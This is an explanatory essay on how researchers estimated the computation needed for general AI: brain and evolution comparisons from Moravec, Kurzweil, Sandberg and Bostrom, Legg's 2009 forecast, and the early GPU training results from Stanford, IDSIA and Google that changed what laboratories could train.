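# Estimating the computation for general AI: projections and hardware supply in early deep learning

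## What a compute projection is made of

A compute projection is an estimate of how much computation a future AI system will need, usually with a forecast of when someone will be able to pay for it. Between about 2009 and 2020, a small number of researchers made such projections for a general learning system, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI). They meant, roughly, an AI system that can learn most of the tasks people can do, though their definitions varied.

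Moravec (1998) had already estimated the processing power of a brain in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* and predicted that cheap machines would supply it in the 2020s. After 2009, the scale of the hardware and the spending grew. In 2012, a team at the University of Toronto trained AlexNet, an image classifier, on two graphics cards. By 2020, the computing for OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million at cloud prices, a figure cited in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023).

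The estimates also began to influence decisions. OpenAI (2024) wrote that in early 2017 its founders started calculating how much computation an AGI might require, and concluded that they would need billions of dollars a year. (OpenAI published this while fighting a lawsuit from its co-founder Elon Musk, and it had an interest in presenting its move to a for-profit structure as a financial necessity.) Projections from those years can now be checked against training runs up to 2026.

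### Units, and what a network does in training

Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2025) defines a FLOP as one floating-point operation, which is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. FLOP measures an amount of work, while FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second) measures a machine's speed. Many papers write "FLOPS" for both, so it helps to check which one an author means.

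A petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does in a day at 10^15 operations per second, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), which used the unit throughout, rounds it to 10^20 and compares it with the kilowatt-hour, which also multiplies a rate by a time. Operation counts from different sources are not always comparable, because chips often perform a multiplication and an addition as a single instruction, which some authors count as one operation. OpenAI counts it as two, as does *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's inputs.

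Training compute is the total FLOP in the final training run of one model. It excludes earlier failed attempts and small experiments, which can use as much compute as the final run or more. In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) guessed that AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, cost about $3 million for the final run and $3–10 million for the whole experiment.

As for what the operations do, a neural network is a long chain of weighted sums. Each artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products, and passes the total through a simple non-linear function. Sze, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks*, explain training with an image classifier. In the forward pass, an image enters the network, the layers compute their sums in turn, and a score comes out for each possible label. The gap between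 those scores and the right answer is the loss. In the backward pass, the program works back from the loss through the layers and finds, for each weight, how a small change would raise or lower the loss. In the update, it moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − (learning rate × gradient of the loss)

Then it repeats this with the next batch of images, often going through the whole collection many times. One full pass through the data is called an epoch.

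The cost of all this follows from counting. The forward pass needs one multiplication and one addition for each connection, so 2 FLOP. The backward pass needs about twice as much, because each layer must work out two things, the gradient for its own weights and the error signal for the layer before it. The update is cheap by comparison, since programs usually add up the gradients of a large batch and change the weights once. That makes 6 FLOP per connection per example. For language models built on the transformer, the architecture behind GPT-3, Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives the usual shortcut:

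training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training examples × epochs

The parameters are the weights and other adjustable numbers. An example here is one token, which is a word or part of a word. Image networks reuse the same weight at many places in a picture, so estimating their computation requires counting connections rather than parameters.

Nearly all of this arithmetic is the multiplication of large matrices, in which the individual products can be computed at the same time. A central processing unit (CPU) has powerful cores that work through tasks more or less in sequence. A graphics processing unit (GPU) has many weaker cores that work simultaneously, so it does better on large numbers of identical calculations, as *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) explains. Engineers call any chip suited to this work an accelerator. Google's own version is the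 tensor processing unit (TPU).

No accelerator reaches its advertised speed in a real training run, partly because its arithmetic units sit idle while data arrives from memory. If a chip reuses no data, each multiply-and-add takes three memory reads and one write. Sze and colleagues calculate that AlexNet's 724 million multiply-and-adds would then need nearly 3 billion memory accesses. In a large cluster, the chips also wait for each other. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a run achieves. OpenAI usually assumed 33% for GPUs, and Epoch AI now gives 30–50% as typical for large runs.

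An outsider who knows the utilisation can estimate training compute in two independent ways. For AlexNet, OpenAI first counted operations. It multiplied 0.75 billion multiply-and-adds by 2, by 3 for the forward and backward passes, by 1.2 million images and by 90 epochs, which gives 0.0054 petaflop/s-days. It then calculated from the hardware. Two cards with a peak of 1.58 × 10^12 FLOP/s each, running for five and a half days at 33% utilisation, give 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. The two results are closer than one should expect, since OpenAI claimed accuracy only to within a factor of two or three. The error is larger when a developer discloses little. Epoch AI classes its GPT-4 figure among estimates for which the true value may be about thirty times higher or lower.

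### Training a model and running it

Once training ends, the weights stay fixed. Running the model, which engineers call inference, takes only the forward pass.

Training a hypothetical model with 1 billion parameters on a single pass through 10 billion tokens takes 6 × 10^9 × 10^10 = 6 × 10^19 FLOP, or about 0.7 petaflop/s-days. Once trained, the model takes 2 × 10^9 FLOP to process each token, so it would have to process 30 billion tokens before running it had used as much computation as training it. A popular product reaches that number quickly, and OpenAI wrote in 2018 that most neural-network computation went to running models rather than training them.

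A projection therefore has to specify whether it estimates the computation needed to train a system or to run it. A comparison with the brain gives the speed, in FLOP/s, at which a machine would have to run to keep up with a person. Estimating the training computation requires multiplying that speed by a learning time, which is a further guess. Training also has to come first, so a forecast of when it becomes affordable gives a date for the first such system, but not the number of copies anyone could afford to operate.

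### The general form

Most projections of training compute reduce to one product and one comparison:

C(t) = S(t) × P(t), and the projected date is the first t at which C(t) ≥ R

C(t) is the computation the best-funded developer can afford at time t. S(t) is what that developer will spend on one training run. P(t) is price-performance, the FLOP a dollar buys. R is the requirement, the FLOP needed to train the system.

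Data sheets and prices give FLOP/s per dollar, and converting that to FLOP per dollar requires a utilisation and a working life. For example, a chip that costs $10,000 might have a peak of 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, achieve a third of it, and last 10^8 seconds, a little over three years. It would perform 10^21 FLOP in its life, so a dollar would buy 10^17 FLOP, excluding electricity and buildings.

Estimates of the three quantities rest on different kinds of evidence, and a forecaster can be right about two and badly wrong about the third.

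Price-performance has the best data. Pilz and colleagues report that it doubled about every two years for AI accelerators between 2006 and 2021. Even so, Carey had to choose in 2018 between a long-run trend of tenfold growth every 4 years and a recent trend of tenfold growth every 12 years.

The spending assumption is a guess about how much people will be willing to spend. Moravec's chart showed how much computation $1,000 would buy, while Grace (2015), writing for the forecasting project AI Impacts, expected someone to build an AI by the time it cost about $1 million at the latest. These budgets differ by a factor of 1,000, or about ten doublings. If price-performance doubles every two years, the choice of budget alone shifts the date by about twenty years, even if two projections agree about brains and chips.

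The evidence is weakest for how much compute general AI would need, because nobody had built such a system. For just one approach, simulating a brain through an eighteen-year childhood, Carey collected estimates ranging from 200 to 7 × 10^13 petaflop/s-days.

When spending and price-performance both grow exponentially, compute grows by the product of their growth factors. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) uses this to separate the two factors in the growth of training compute. If the training compute of leading models doubles every six months, it grows sixteenfold in two years. Improvements in chip price-performance account for a factor of two, so spending must have grown eightfold.

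R also changes over time, because better algorithms lower it. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured how much computation successive designs needed to match AlexNet's accuracy on a standard image test. In 2019 this took 44 times less computation than in 2012, a halving every 16 months. A projection can include this gain by dividing R by it, or by multiplying C by it and calling the result "effective compute", but doing both counts the gain twice.

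I would not carry the 16 months over to general AI with much confidence, and Hernandez and Brown did not either.

Their result depends on the task and on details of the baseline. Machine translation improved 61-fold in three years. The factor would have been 30 if the original AlexNet run had stopped at 62 epochs instead of 90. They also thought the same techniques might bring only small gains on some reasoning tasks, but they argued that the method understates progress because it cannot measure advances that make a task possible for the first time.

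The scheme also assumes that computation is the limiting factor, so strictly it projects only when hardware will stop being the obstacle. Moravec recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that John McCarthy, a founder of AI research and his own adviser, held that existing computers were already sufficient and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs. If McCarthy was right, the date on which C(t) passes R has little to do with when AGI arrives. Carey's milestones are similarly conditional, since they assume a learning algorithm as efficient as the brain's.

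### How far an error in R moves the date

A quantity with doubling time d grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) in time t. Growing tenfold takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 doublings, whatever the starting point.

In an invented example, a developer spends $10 million on a training run at 10^17 FLOP per dollar, which buys 10^24 FLOP today. The forecaster's best guess for R is 10^27 FLOP, but the true value could be ten times lower or higher.

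| Requirement R | Doublings needed | Wait if C doubles every 2 years | Wait if C doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 6.6 | 13.3 years | 2.2 years |
| 10^27 FLOP | 10.0 | 19.9 years | 3.3 years |
| 10^28 FLOP | 13.3 | 26.6 years | 4.4 years |

A tenfold error in R moves the date by about 6.6 years at the slow rate and about 13 months at the fast one. The slow rate is roughly the growth that cheaper chips allow on a flat budget. The fast rate is close to the 3.4-month doubling time that OpenAI measured in 2018 for the largest training runs. The choice between the two columns matters more here than a tenfold error in R.

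If price-performance still doubles only every two years, the rest of the growth in the fast column has to come from higher spending. A single run of 10^27 FLOP in 3.3 years would then cost about $3.2 billion, and a run of 10^28 would cost about $21.5 billion. Carey took $20 billion as the most that a private company might put into one experiment. So a tenfold underestimate of the compute needed delays the projected date by only 13 months in the fast column, but it can push spending past that limit, after which compute grows only at the slow column's rate.

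Forecasters have estimated R in three ways. They have compared machines with biology, using the computation of a brain, a human lifetime or evolution as a guide to what a machine will need. They have extrapolated the growth in compute across past training runs to estimate the size at which a general system might appear. They have also used fitted scaling laws, which relate a model's error to its size, data or training compute, to estimate the computation at which the error would be low enough. The biological comparisons came first because there were few large training runs to extrapolate from before 2012.

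## Before 2012: estimates from brains and evolution

Some forecasters who used biology to estimate R calculated how fast a computer would have to run to do what a brain does. Others estimated how much computation it would take to repeat the evolution that produced the brain.

### Moravec's retina

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, knew how many computer instructions it took to find an edge in a camera image. The retina, a layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, does a similar job with about 100 million neurons. Moravec used this comparison to estimate the computing power of nerve tissue in MIPS (millions of instructions per second).

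1. The retina makes about a million edge and motion detections per image and handles about ten images a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes 10^6 × 10 × 100 = 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
3. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so matching the brain takes about 10^14 instructions per second, or 100 million MIPS.

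Moravec checked his brain estimate against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions to examine each position, so Deep Blue was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS at chess, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support, because nobody had measured that fraction. If the brain estimate had been ten times higher, one three-hundredth might have seemed just as plausible.

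Moravec estimated the computation needed to reproduce the brain's function, not to simulate its cells. Dividing 10^14 instructions per second among 100 billion neurons gives each one 1,000 per second, which he conceded was probably too few to simulate a neuron. He had in mind efficient programs that reproduce what groups of a thousand neurons do together.

To estimate a date, Moravec asked when a machine of this speed would cost about $1,000. AI programs ran at about 500 MIPS in 1998, so reaching this speed would take another 17.6 doublings. He reported that computer capacity had doubled every two years after World War II, every 18 months in the 1980s, and every 12 months in the late 1990s. At those rates, the machine would arrive in 2033, 2024 or 2016. Moravec himself predicted the 2020s.

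Larger budgets would have made the date much earlier. According to the Foresight Institute, a $30 million IBM Blue Gene supercomputer had passed 10^14 operations per second by about 2008. Moravec had expected supercomputers to reach that speed early, but he saw no reason to use one to imitate a single person when millions of people were available.

He also had to explain why AI had achieved so little in forty years if faster computers drove its progress. He answered that AI researchers had not been using faster ones. Between 1960 and 1990, computers became 100,000 times more powerful, but individual AI programs kept running at about 1 MIPS because the field moved from the largest machines to cheap workstations.

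The economist Robin Hanson was unconvinced. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), he pointed out that Moravec's examples of progress, such as chess and speech recognition, came from fields that many AI researchers had avoided because they thought computer speed was the bottleneck. Those researchers worked instead on problems they thought were limited by knowledge, where faster chips might do little to help. Moravec replied that most human competence is unconscious and needs both enormous speed and enormous stores of knowledge. He granted that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received vast computing power.

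Moravec then sketched a model of the trade-off between the number of researchers and the power of their computers. A thousand researchers each cost $100,000 a year and use a 100-MIPS computer that costs the same. If the price of computing halves every year, their machines reach 100 million MIPS in year 20. If the funder keeps only ten researchers and gives each a $10 million machine, they reach that speed in year 14, only six years sooner. Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error in that time.

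In the same commentary, Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist, questioned extrapolating from the retina to the brain, because the retina is flat and highly specialised while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network. He preferred to compare neuron counts. The brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, and Sandberg concluded that Moravec's figure might be ten to a hundred times too low. But this ratio is smaller than Moravec's 100,000, so it lowers the estimate to between 10^12 and 10^13 instructions per second.

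Sandberg's other estimate was higher. He divided the cortex into about 10^8 columns of around 100 neurons, connected each column to 1% of the others, and assumed 100 signals a second along each link. At one instruction per signal, the total is 10^16 instructions per second, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Moravec argued that volume was the better measure, since evolution can build two small neurons as easily as one large one. He accepted that the retina might be untypical, but said that the error could be in either direction.

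### Kurzweil and hearing

The inventor Ray Kurzweil applied the same method to other parts of the brain in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Computer models of the auditory system needed about 10^11 calculations per second to locate sounds as well as a person can. The brain regions that do this hold about a thousandth of the brain's neurons, which gives an estimate of 10^14 for the whole brain. Scaling up a simulation of part of the cerebellum in the same way gave an estimate of 10^15. Kurzweil adopted 10^16 to be cautious.

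Ray Kurzweil's best-known forecast date is 2029, when he expected a computer to pass the Turing test by conversing so well that a judge could not tell it from a person. He first gave that date in 1999 and still defended it in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ray Kurzweil* episode.

Moravec's and Kurzweil's estimates were within a factor of 100 of each other, but they shared a weakness. Both relied mainly on sensory processing, because engineers had working programs for it that they could compare with nerve tissue. Nobody had a program that matched the brain regions involved in planning or abstract thought, so nobody could check whether those regions do more computation per neuron than sensory regions.

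### The cost of copying a brain

Ten years after commenting on Moravec's paper, Sandberg returned to the question with the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), they considered scanning a particular brain in detail and running a software copy of it, which they called an emulation. In their usage, a simulation reproduces a system's outward results, while an emulation also reproduces the internal processes that cause them.

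Emulating a brain does not require knowing what each region computes. Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesized that engineers would need only a complete record of the brain's small parts and the rules by which each part changes over time. They could then run the copy without understanding how it produces intelligence. They would have to decide how small the parts must be, and the amount of computation required depends almost entirely on that decision.

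The roadmap's estimates ranged from 10^15 FLOP/s for an averaged model of groups of neurons to 10^43 FLOP/s for a model of the random behaviour of single molecules. The table gives the three levels of detail that participants in the project's 2007 workshop thought most plausible, with figures from AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*.

| Level of detail | What the program tracks | FLOP/s | Earliest year for $1 million, supercomputer trend | Earliest year for $1 million, commodity trend |
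|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking neural network | When each neuron fires, and the state of its connections | 10^18 | 2019 | 2042 |
| Electrophysiology | Also voltages, currents and ion channels within each neuron | 10^22 | 2033 | 2068 |
| Metabolome | Also concentrations of chemicals within each neuron | 10^25 | 2044 | 2087 |

The figures span so many powers of ten because each finer level of detail adds quantities that the program must recalculate many times per simulated second. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) took its figures for single neurons from the roadmap. A very simple model neuron needs about 1,000 FLOP per simulated second. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which calculates the electrical currents through the cell's membrane, needs 1.2 million. Dividing the neuron into many compartments multiplies the computation by another 1,000 to 10,000. A model that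 treats groups of neurons as units can need 100 to 1,000 times less computation than the simple one.

Multiplying the computation per neuron by 10^11 neurons gives about 10^14 FLOP/s for the simple model, 10^17 for the Hodgkin-Huxley model, and up to 10^21 for the compartmental model. Carey later noticed that these per-neuron figures are two to three orders of magnitude lower than those implied by published whole-brain estimates. So even estimates that assume the same level of detail can differ by a factor of several hundred.

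Going from spiking networks to the metabolome multiplies the required FLOP/s by ten million, but it delays the projected date by only 25 years on the supercomputer trend and 45 on the commodity trend. Both delays assume that the trends continue for decades. Sandberg and Bostrom called the roadmap a first draft and stressed how speculative much of it was.

### From a brain's speed to a childhood

The usual learning time by which to multiply these speeds is a human childhood. Eighteen years is about 5.7 × 10^8 seconds, so on Moravec's figure a childhood takes

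10^14 × 5.7 × 10^8 = 5.7 × 10^22 operations,

or about 660 petaflop/s-days if one instruction counts as one FLOP. The next table repeats the calculation for the other estimates and prices each at 10^17 FLOP per dollar, as in the earlier examples.

| Brain estimate | FLOP/s | FLOP for 18 years | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 10^14 | 5.7 × 10^22 | $570,000 |
| Kurzweil | 10^16 | 5.7 × 10^24 | $57 million |
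| Spiking neural network | 10^18 | 5.7 × 10^26 | $5.7 billion |
| Electrophysiology | 10^22 | 5.7 × 10^30 | $57 trillion |
| Metabolome | 10^25 | 5.7 × 10^33 | $57 quadrillion |

A university could pay for the first childhood, a large company for the third, and nobody for the last two.

The training need not take eighteen years. Moravec expected factories to train robots on computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the one inside each robot, and then to copy the result into every machine. At that ratio, eighteen years of training would take less than a week. The difficulty would be supplying the experience that quickly. It would have to come from recordings or a simulated world, because a robot moving through the real world could not gather eighteen years of experience in a week.

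The table also counts only the computation for one successful attempt, by a program that learns as efficiently as a child and starts with the equivalent of whatever evolution has built into an infant's brain. An estimate based on childhood leaves out the computation needed to find such a program.

### Repeating evolution

Evolution found a design for general intelligence by trial and error. Engineers could in principle imitate this process with a genetic algorithm, a program that varies a set of designs, tests them, keeps the better ones and repeats. Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computation this would take if the program had to simulate as many neurons as natural selection acted on.

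Shulman and Bostrom counted neurons rather than animals because testing designs usually takes most of the computation in a genetic algorithm, and testing a design for intelligence requires letting it develop, learn and act. Most of the world's neurons may belong to insects. There are about 10^19 insects, and if each had the 10^5 neurons of a fruit fly, they would have 10^24 in total. Shulman and Bostrom called this a high guess, since most small insects may have only a few thousand neurons. They multiplied it by ten to allow for all other animals, which gives 10^25. Humans add little to the total, because before agriculture they had fewer than 10^18 neurons combined.

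For the duration they took a billion years, longer than nervous systems have existed, or about 3.2 × 10^16 seconds. Their costs per neuron range from about 1 to 10^10 FLOP per simulated second. The product is

10^25 × 3.2 × 10^16 × (1 to 10^10) ≈ 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP.

To finish within a year, a computer would have to run at 10^34 to 10^44 FLOP/s. (Shulman and Bostrom printed 10^31 for the lower end, but their inputs multiply to 10^34.) The fastest supercomputer when they wrote, Japan's K computer, ran at 10^16. Commodity computers were becoming ten times faster about every 6.7 years, and at that rate closing the gap of 18 to 28 powers of ten would take about 120 to 190 years.

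The true requirement could be far lower. Much of natural selection acted on traits an engineer can ignore, such as immune systems, and it often worked against intelligence, because large brains use energy and mature slowly. Shulman and Bostrom thought that avoiding such waste might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and they knew of no good basis for choosing among these. That uncertainty is twice as wide as the uncertainty about how to model a neuron. Existing machines could repeat evolution if the reduction is 25 orders of magnitude, but the approach would be useless if it is only 5.

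The requirement could also be higher, because the estimate covers the simulated animals' nervous systems but not their bodies and surroundings. Shulman and Bostrom expected a simple artificial environment to work better than a faithful copy of nature, though a sceptic could insist on more realism.

A more awkward problem is that evolution on Earth may have been lucky. Intelligent observers will always find that intelligence evolved on their planet, even if this happens on only one planet in 10^1000. If it were that rare, a computer that used 10^51 FLOP to repeat Earth's history would almost certainly fail to produce intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom found that estimates of how hard intelligence is to evolve depend partly on disputed rules for reasoning from one's own existence. They argued that the evolutionary record rules out many particular ways in which intelligence might have been extremely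 hard to evolve, but not the general possibility.

### Simulating a brain and matching it

One objection to both kinds of estimate is that copying a system can take far more computation than doing its job. In an extreme example that he used for another purpose, Moravec rated the brain at 100 million MIPS but a person doing general-purpose calculation at less than a millionth of one MIPS. A computer that did sums by simulating a person would therefore use about 10^14 times more computation than necessary. Nobody knows the factor for reasoning or language. It is probably much smaller, since brains evolved for something closer to those tasks, but it could still be large enough to make the emulation figures irrelevant to AI.

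Later comparisons support the lower figures. AI Impacts cites the engineer Eric Drexler, who compared narrow AI programs with the brain regions that do similar work and concluded that a machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s exceeds the brain's basic functional capacity. AI Impacts also made an estimate from the number of signals that cross the brain's connections each second. If brains balance communication and calculation as computers do, this number implies between about 10^16 and 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. AI Impacts had not investigated whether brains do so.

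A second objection, close to McCarthy's, is that speed does not supply a learning algorithm. The physicist Włodzisław Duch reminded Moravec that the Fifth Generation project had promised machines capable of enormous numbers of logical inferences per second. Duch thought the project had produced little, and that intelligence required both speed and the right structure. Moravec answered that scale mattered more than most AI researchers believed. He noted that nobody expects human intelligence from a mouse, whose brain is only about 1,000 times smaller than a person's, while AI researchers had been working with a hundred million times too little computing power. His reply shows that too little computation can prevent intelligence, but not that enough computation will produce it.

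Defenders of brain comparisons can accept both objections and still use the figures. The brain is proof that some finite amount of computation is sufficient, as *Superintelligent AI is possible in the 2020s* argues, and a better design might need less. If emulating the brain takes more computation than matching its function, the emulation figures are still useful as upper bounds. Even a rough bound can settle some disagreements about dates, because computing power has grown exponentially. In 1998, according to Moravec, many experienced AI researchers expected intelligent machines to take a few centuries. Anyone who accepted the roadmap's trends could no longer attribute such a delay to hardware, because those trends made even the metabolome level affordable by 2087.

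This defence works for the hardware but only partly for AI. The brain shows that 10^14 or 10^18 FLOP/s is enough for a system with the brain's algorithm, but engineers did not have that algorithm. The evolution estimate was meant to cover the computation needed to find it, but its range is too wide to give a useful date. Joseph Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra, researchers at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, later tried to put probabilities on such estimates.

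### Legg's forecast

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, was studying theoretical neuroscience in London when he wrote the blog post *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* in December 2009. Legg (2009) plotted the speed of the fastest supercomputers over fifty years and predicted about 10^18 FLOP/s by 2020 and 10^20 before 2030. He concluded that computing power was unlikely to hold back AGI any longer, and that the main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms. He thought more computing power would still help them search for those algorithms and would let less efficient ones succeed.

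Legg was optimistic about the algorithms because of what he had learned about the brain. Neuroscientists had found that the brain learns from rewards much like temporal difference learning, an existing machine-learning method that adjusts predictions as new evidence arrives. The cortex was much less well understood. Legg did not expect neuroscientists to explain it soon, but he guessed that within ten years machine-learning researchers would build networks that could do its job.

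He gave 2025 as the most likely year for roughly human-level AGI and 2028 as the mean, with a 90% chance that it would arrive between 2018 and 2036. The mean was later than the most likely year because he gave some weight to the 2030s.

Carl Shulman, who later wrote the evolution paper with Bostrom, objected in the comments that the range was too narrow. He wrote that other people with similar expertise disagreed with Legg, and that the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum disagreed strongly. Shulman argued that to be 90% sure, Legg would need to explain why they were wrong. Legg replied that very few people followed both neuroscience and the growth of computing, and that those he had asked mostly shared his view, though he admitted his sample was probably biased.

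Shulman made the stronger case in this exchange. Legg thought that computing power was no longer an obstacle and that the real uncertainty was in algorithms, but his post argues in detail about computing power and offers mostly personal judgement about algorithms.

At the end of 2011, Legg kept the same mean and most likely year, assuming that nothing like a nuclear war intervened. But in an interview that year, he gave 2018, 2028 and 2050 as the dates by which AGI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving, which puts much more weight on a late arrival than his 2009 range did. In Patel's 2023 interview, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, he still expected AGI around 2028.

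In the 2009 post, Legg also wrote that a PC with two high-end graphics cards could multiply matrices at about 10^13 FLOP/s. Even at that speed, the computation in a childhood, based on Moravec's estimate for the brain, would have taken 180 years. But Legg had read a paper in which less powerful cards trained deep belief networks, an early form of deep learning, about 100 times faster than a CPU.

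## 2009 to 2014: graphics processors change what a laboratory can train

At Stanford University, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) obtained a result of the kind that impressed Legg. *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* reported that a single graphics card could train a deep belief network with 100 million parameters in about a day, while an ordinary processor needed several weeks. The paper's examples of earlier deep belief networks had only 1.6 to 3.8 million parameters. Over the next five years, experiments like this one changed how much computation a small laboratory could put into a network, and so what researchers thought was feasible.

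### Why a chip for games suited neural networks

To display a video game, a computer has to calculate the colour of every pixel on the screen many times a second, mostly by repeating the same short calculation. Chip designers therefore gave GPUs many simple arithmetic units. The card at Stanford, NVIDIA's GeForce GTX 280, had 240 of them, while the computer's main processor had two cores. GPUs suit the matrix multiplications of a neural network because they use more of their transistors for arithmetic than a CPU core does, which uses many of its own to store recent data and manage complicated sequences of instructions.

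GPUs also need fast memory to keep their arithmetic units supplied with data. The GTX 280 could read its main memory at about 100 gigabytes per second, several times the speed of a CPU's memory. It also had small memories next to the arithmetic units that were about ten times faster than its main memory. Power limits were making it hard to raise the clock speed of CPUs, so manufacturers were adding cores instead. Anyone who wanted much more speed would have to write parallel programs for either kind of chip.

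Gamers paid for the development of GPUs. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, puts the cost of designing a new generation of chip at $30–80 million. Recovering that design cost from 1,000 research laboratories would require $30,000–80,000 from each, compared with $3–8 each from ten million gamers. Engineers built specialized chips for neural networks in the 1990s, but Hooker argues that without a consumer market they could not sell enough to continue.

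Researchers had tried neural networks on GPUs by 2005, with modest gains. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) explain in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* that programmers then had to rewrite the whole problem as a series of graphics operations. In 2007, NVIDIA released CUDA, a programming language similar to C that made this unnecessary.

### What one card could do

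Raina and colleagues still had to reorganise their program around the card, because copying data between the computer's memory and the card can take longer than the calculation. They kept all the network's parameters on the card throughout training and sent the images over in large batches.

They then timed the training of single layers of different sizes. The table shows how long each machine took to process a million examples.

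| Weights in the layer | Two-core CPU | GPU | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 million | 8.3 minutes | 39 seconds | 13 |
| 4.2 million | 50 minutes | 3.1 minutes | 16 |
| 36.9 million | 26 hours | 23 minutes | 68 |
| 45.1 million | 35 hours | 29 minutes | 73 |

Raina and colleagues' timings suggest that the larger speed-ups came more from the CPU slowing down than from the GPU's efficiency with big matrices, which was the explanation they gave. Between the second and third rows, the number of weights rises about ninefold. The GPU's time rises roughly in proportion, by 7.5-fold, but the CPU's time rises 31-fold, so the CPU takes much longer per weight.

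The speedup also depended on the design of the network. When each unit received input from only a small patch of the image, the GPU was about 10 times faster. For sparse coding, another learning method, it was 5 to 15 times faster. A forecaster who wanted a single figure for the GPU speedup could have found values ranging from 5 to 73 in this paper alone.

Cireşan and colleagues, at the Swiss research institute IDSIA, used the same model of card to test whether plain networks with many layers could be trained by backpropagation, the procedure of forward and backward passes described earlier. Most researchers thought this was too hard, but Cireşan and colleagues suspected that such networks only needed more training time. They used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Before each pass through the data, their program slightly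 rotated, stretched and distorted every training image, so the network hardly ever saw the same one twice.

"Deep, Big, Simple Neural Nets for Handwritten Digit Recognition" (2010) describes five networks with 1.3 to 12.1 million weights. The smallest took 23 hours to train and misread 0.49% of the test digits. The largest took 114.5 hours and misread 0.35%. The GPU ran the main training routines 40 times faster than the CPU, so training the largest network on the CPU would have taken roughly six months.

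The best earlier result was an error rate of 0.39%. The improvement that Cireşan and colleagues called significant was only four digits in 10,000, which could easily be chance. The more important result is that a simple method from the 1980s, given enough computing power, had caught up with much more elaborate ones. The group concluded that progress in hardware might matter more than progress in algorithms, which is close to what Moravec had argued. Handwritten digits are weak evidence for such a general claim, though, because the older methods already read more than 99.6% of them correctly.

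### Google's 16,000 cores and Stanford's three machines

Another way to get more computation was to use many ordinary processors, as Google did. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) trained a network with a billion connections on 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 CPU cores. They reported that other large networks of the time had around 10 million parameters.

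The network was an autoencoder, trained to reproduce its own input, so nobody had to label the images. Le and colleagues took one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos and trained the network on these frames for three days. They ran five copies of the network at once, each divided among 169 machines and trained on a different fifth of the data. The copies sent their gradients to a shared set of servers without waiting for one another, so a slow machine delayed only its own copy.

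Afterwards, Le and colleagues looked for single neurons that responded to faces. The best one distinguished faces from other images with 81.7% accuracy, compared with 64.8% for always answering "no face". Other neurons responded to human bodies and to cats, and the cat finding made the project famous. After additional training on labelled images, the network classified 15.8% of images correctly among 22,000 categories, a 70% relative improvement on the previous best.

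Coates, Huval and colleagues then set out to do this with GPUs in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (2013). COTS means commercial off-the-shelf, and HPC means high-performance computing. Andrew Ng of Stanford worked on both projects, and one of his co-authors on the second worked for NVIDIA.

The main difficulty for Coates and colleagues was moving data between machines. If every GPU held a complete copy of a network with 250 million parameters, which fill a gigabyte, it could calculate a gradient in milliseconds per image but would need at least eight seconds to send it to another machine over ordinary Ethernet. They instead gave each GPU a different region of the image and the neurons that process it, so the GPUs mainly had to exchange the values along the borders. They connected the machines with InfiniBand, a much faster kind of network used in supercomputers.

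| | Google | Stanford, small system | Stanford, full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | 1,000 | 3 | 16 |
| Main processors | 16,000 CPU cores | 12 GPUs | 64 GPUs |
| Parameters | 1 billion | 1 billion | 11.2 billion |
| Training time | 3 days | "a couple of days" | About 3 days |
| Reported cost | About $1 million | About $20,000 | No figure |

The costs come from The Register's *Google Brain king slashes cost of AI gear* (2013), which took them from *Wired*. By those figures, Stanford needed about 1/330 as many machines as Google but 1/50 as much money, because each of its machines cost more. The workloads were similar but not identical, since Google trained all the layers together and Stanford trained them in stages.

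These prices are also for buying the equipment, which lasts much longer than three days. If the machines last three years, three days' use accounts for about $2,700 of the price of Google's system and about $55 of the price of Stanford's. A university could have afforded $2,700 but would have struggled to find 1,000 connected machines for three days, and Coates and colleagues thought that most researchers in the field had the same difficulty.

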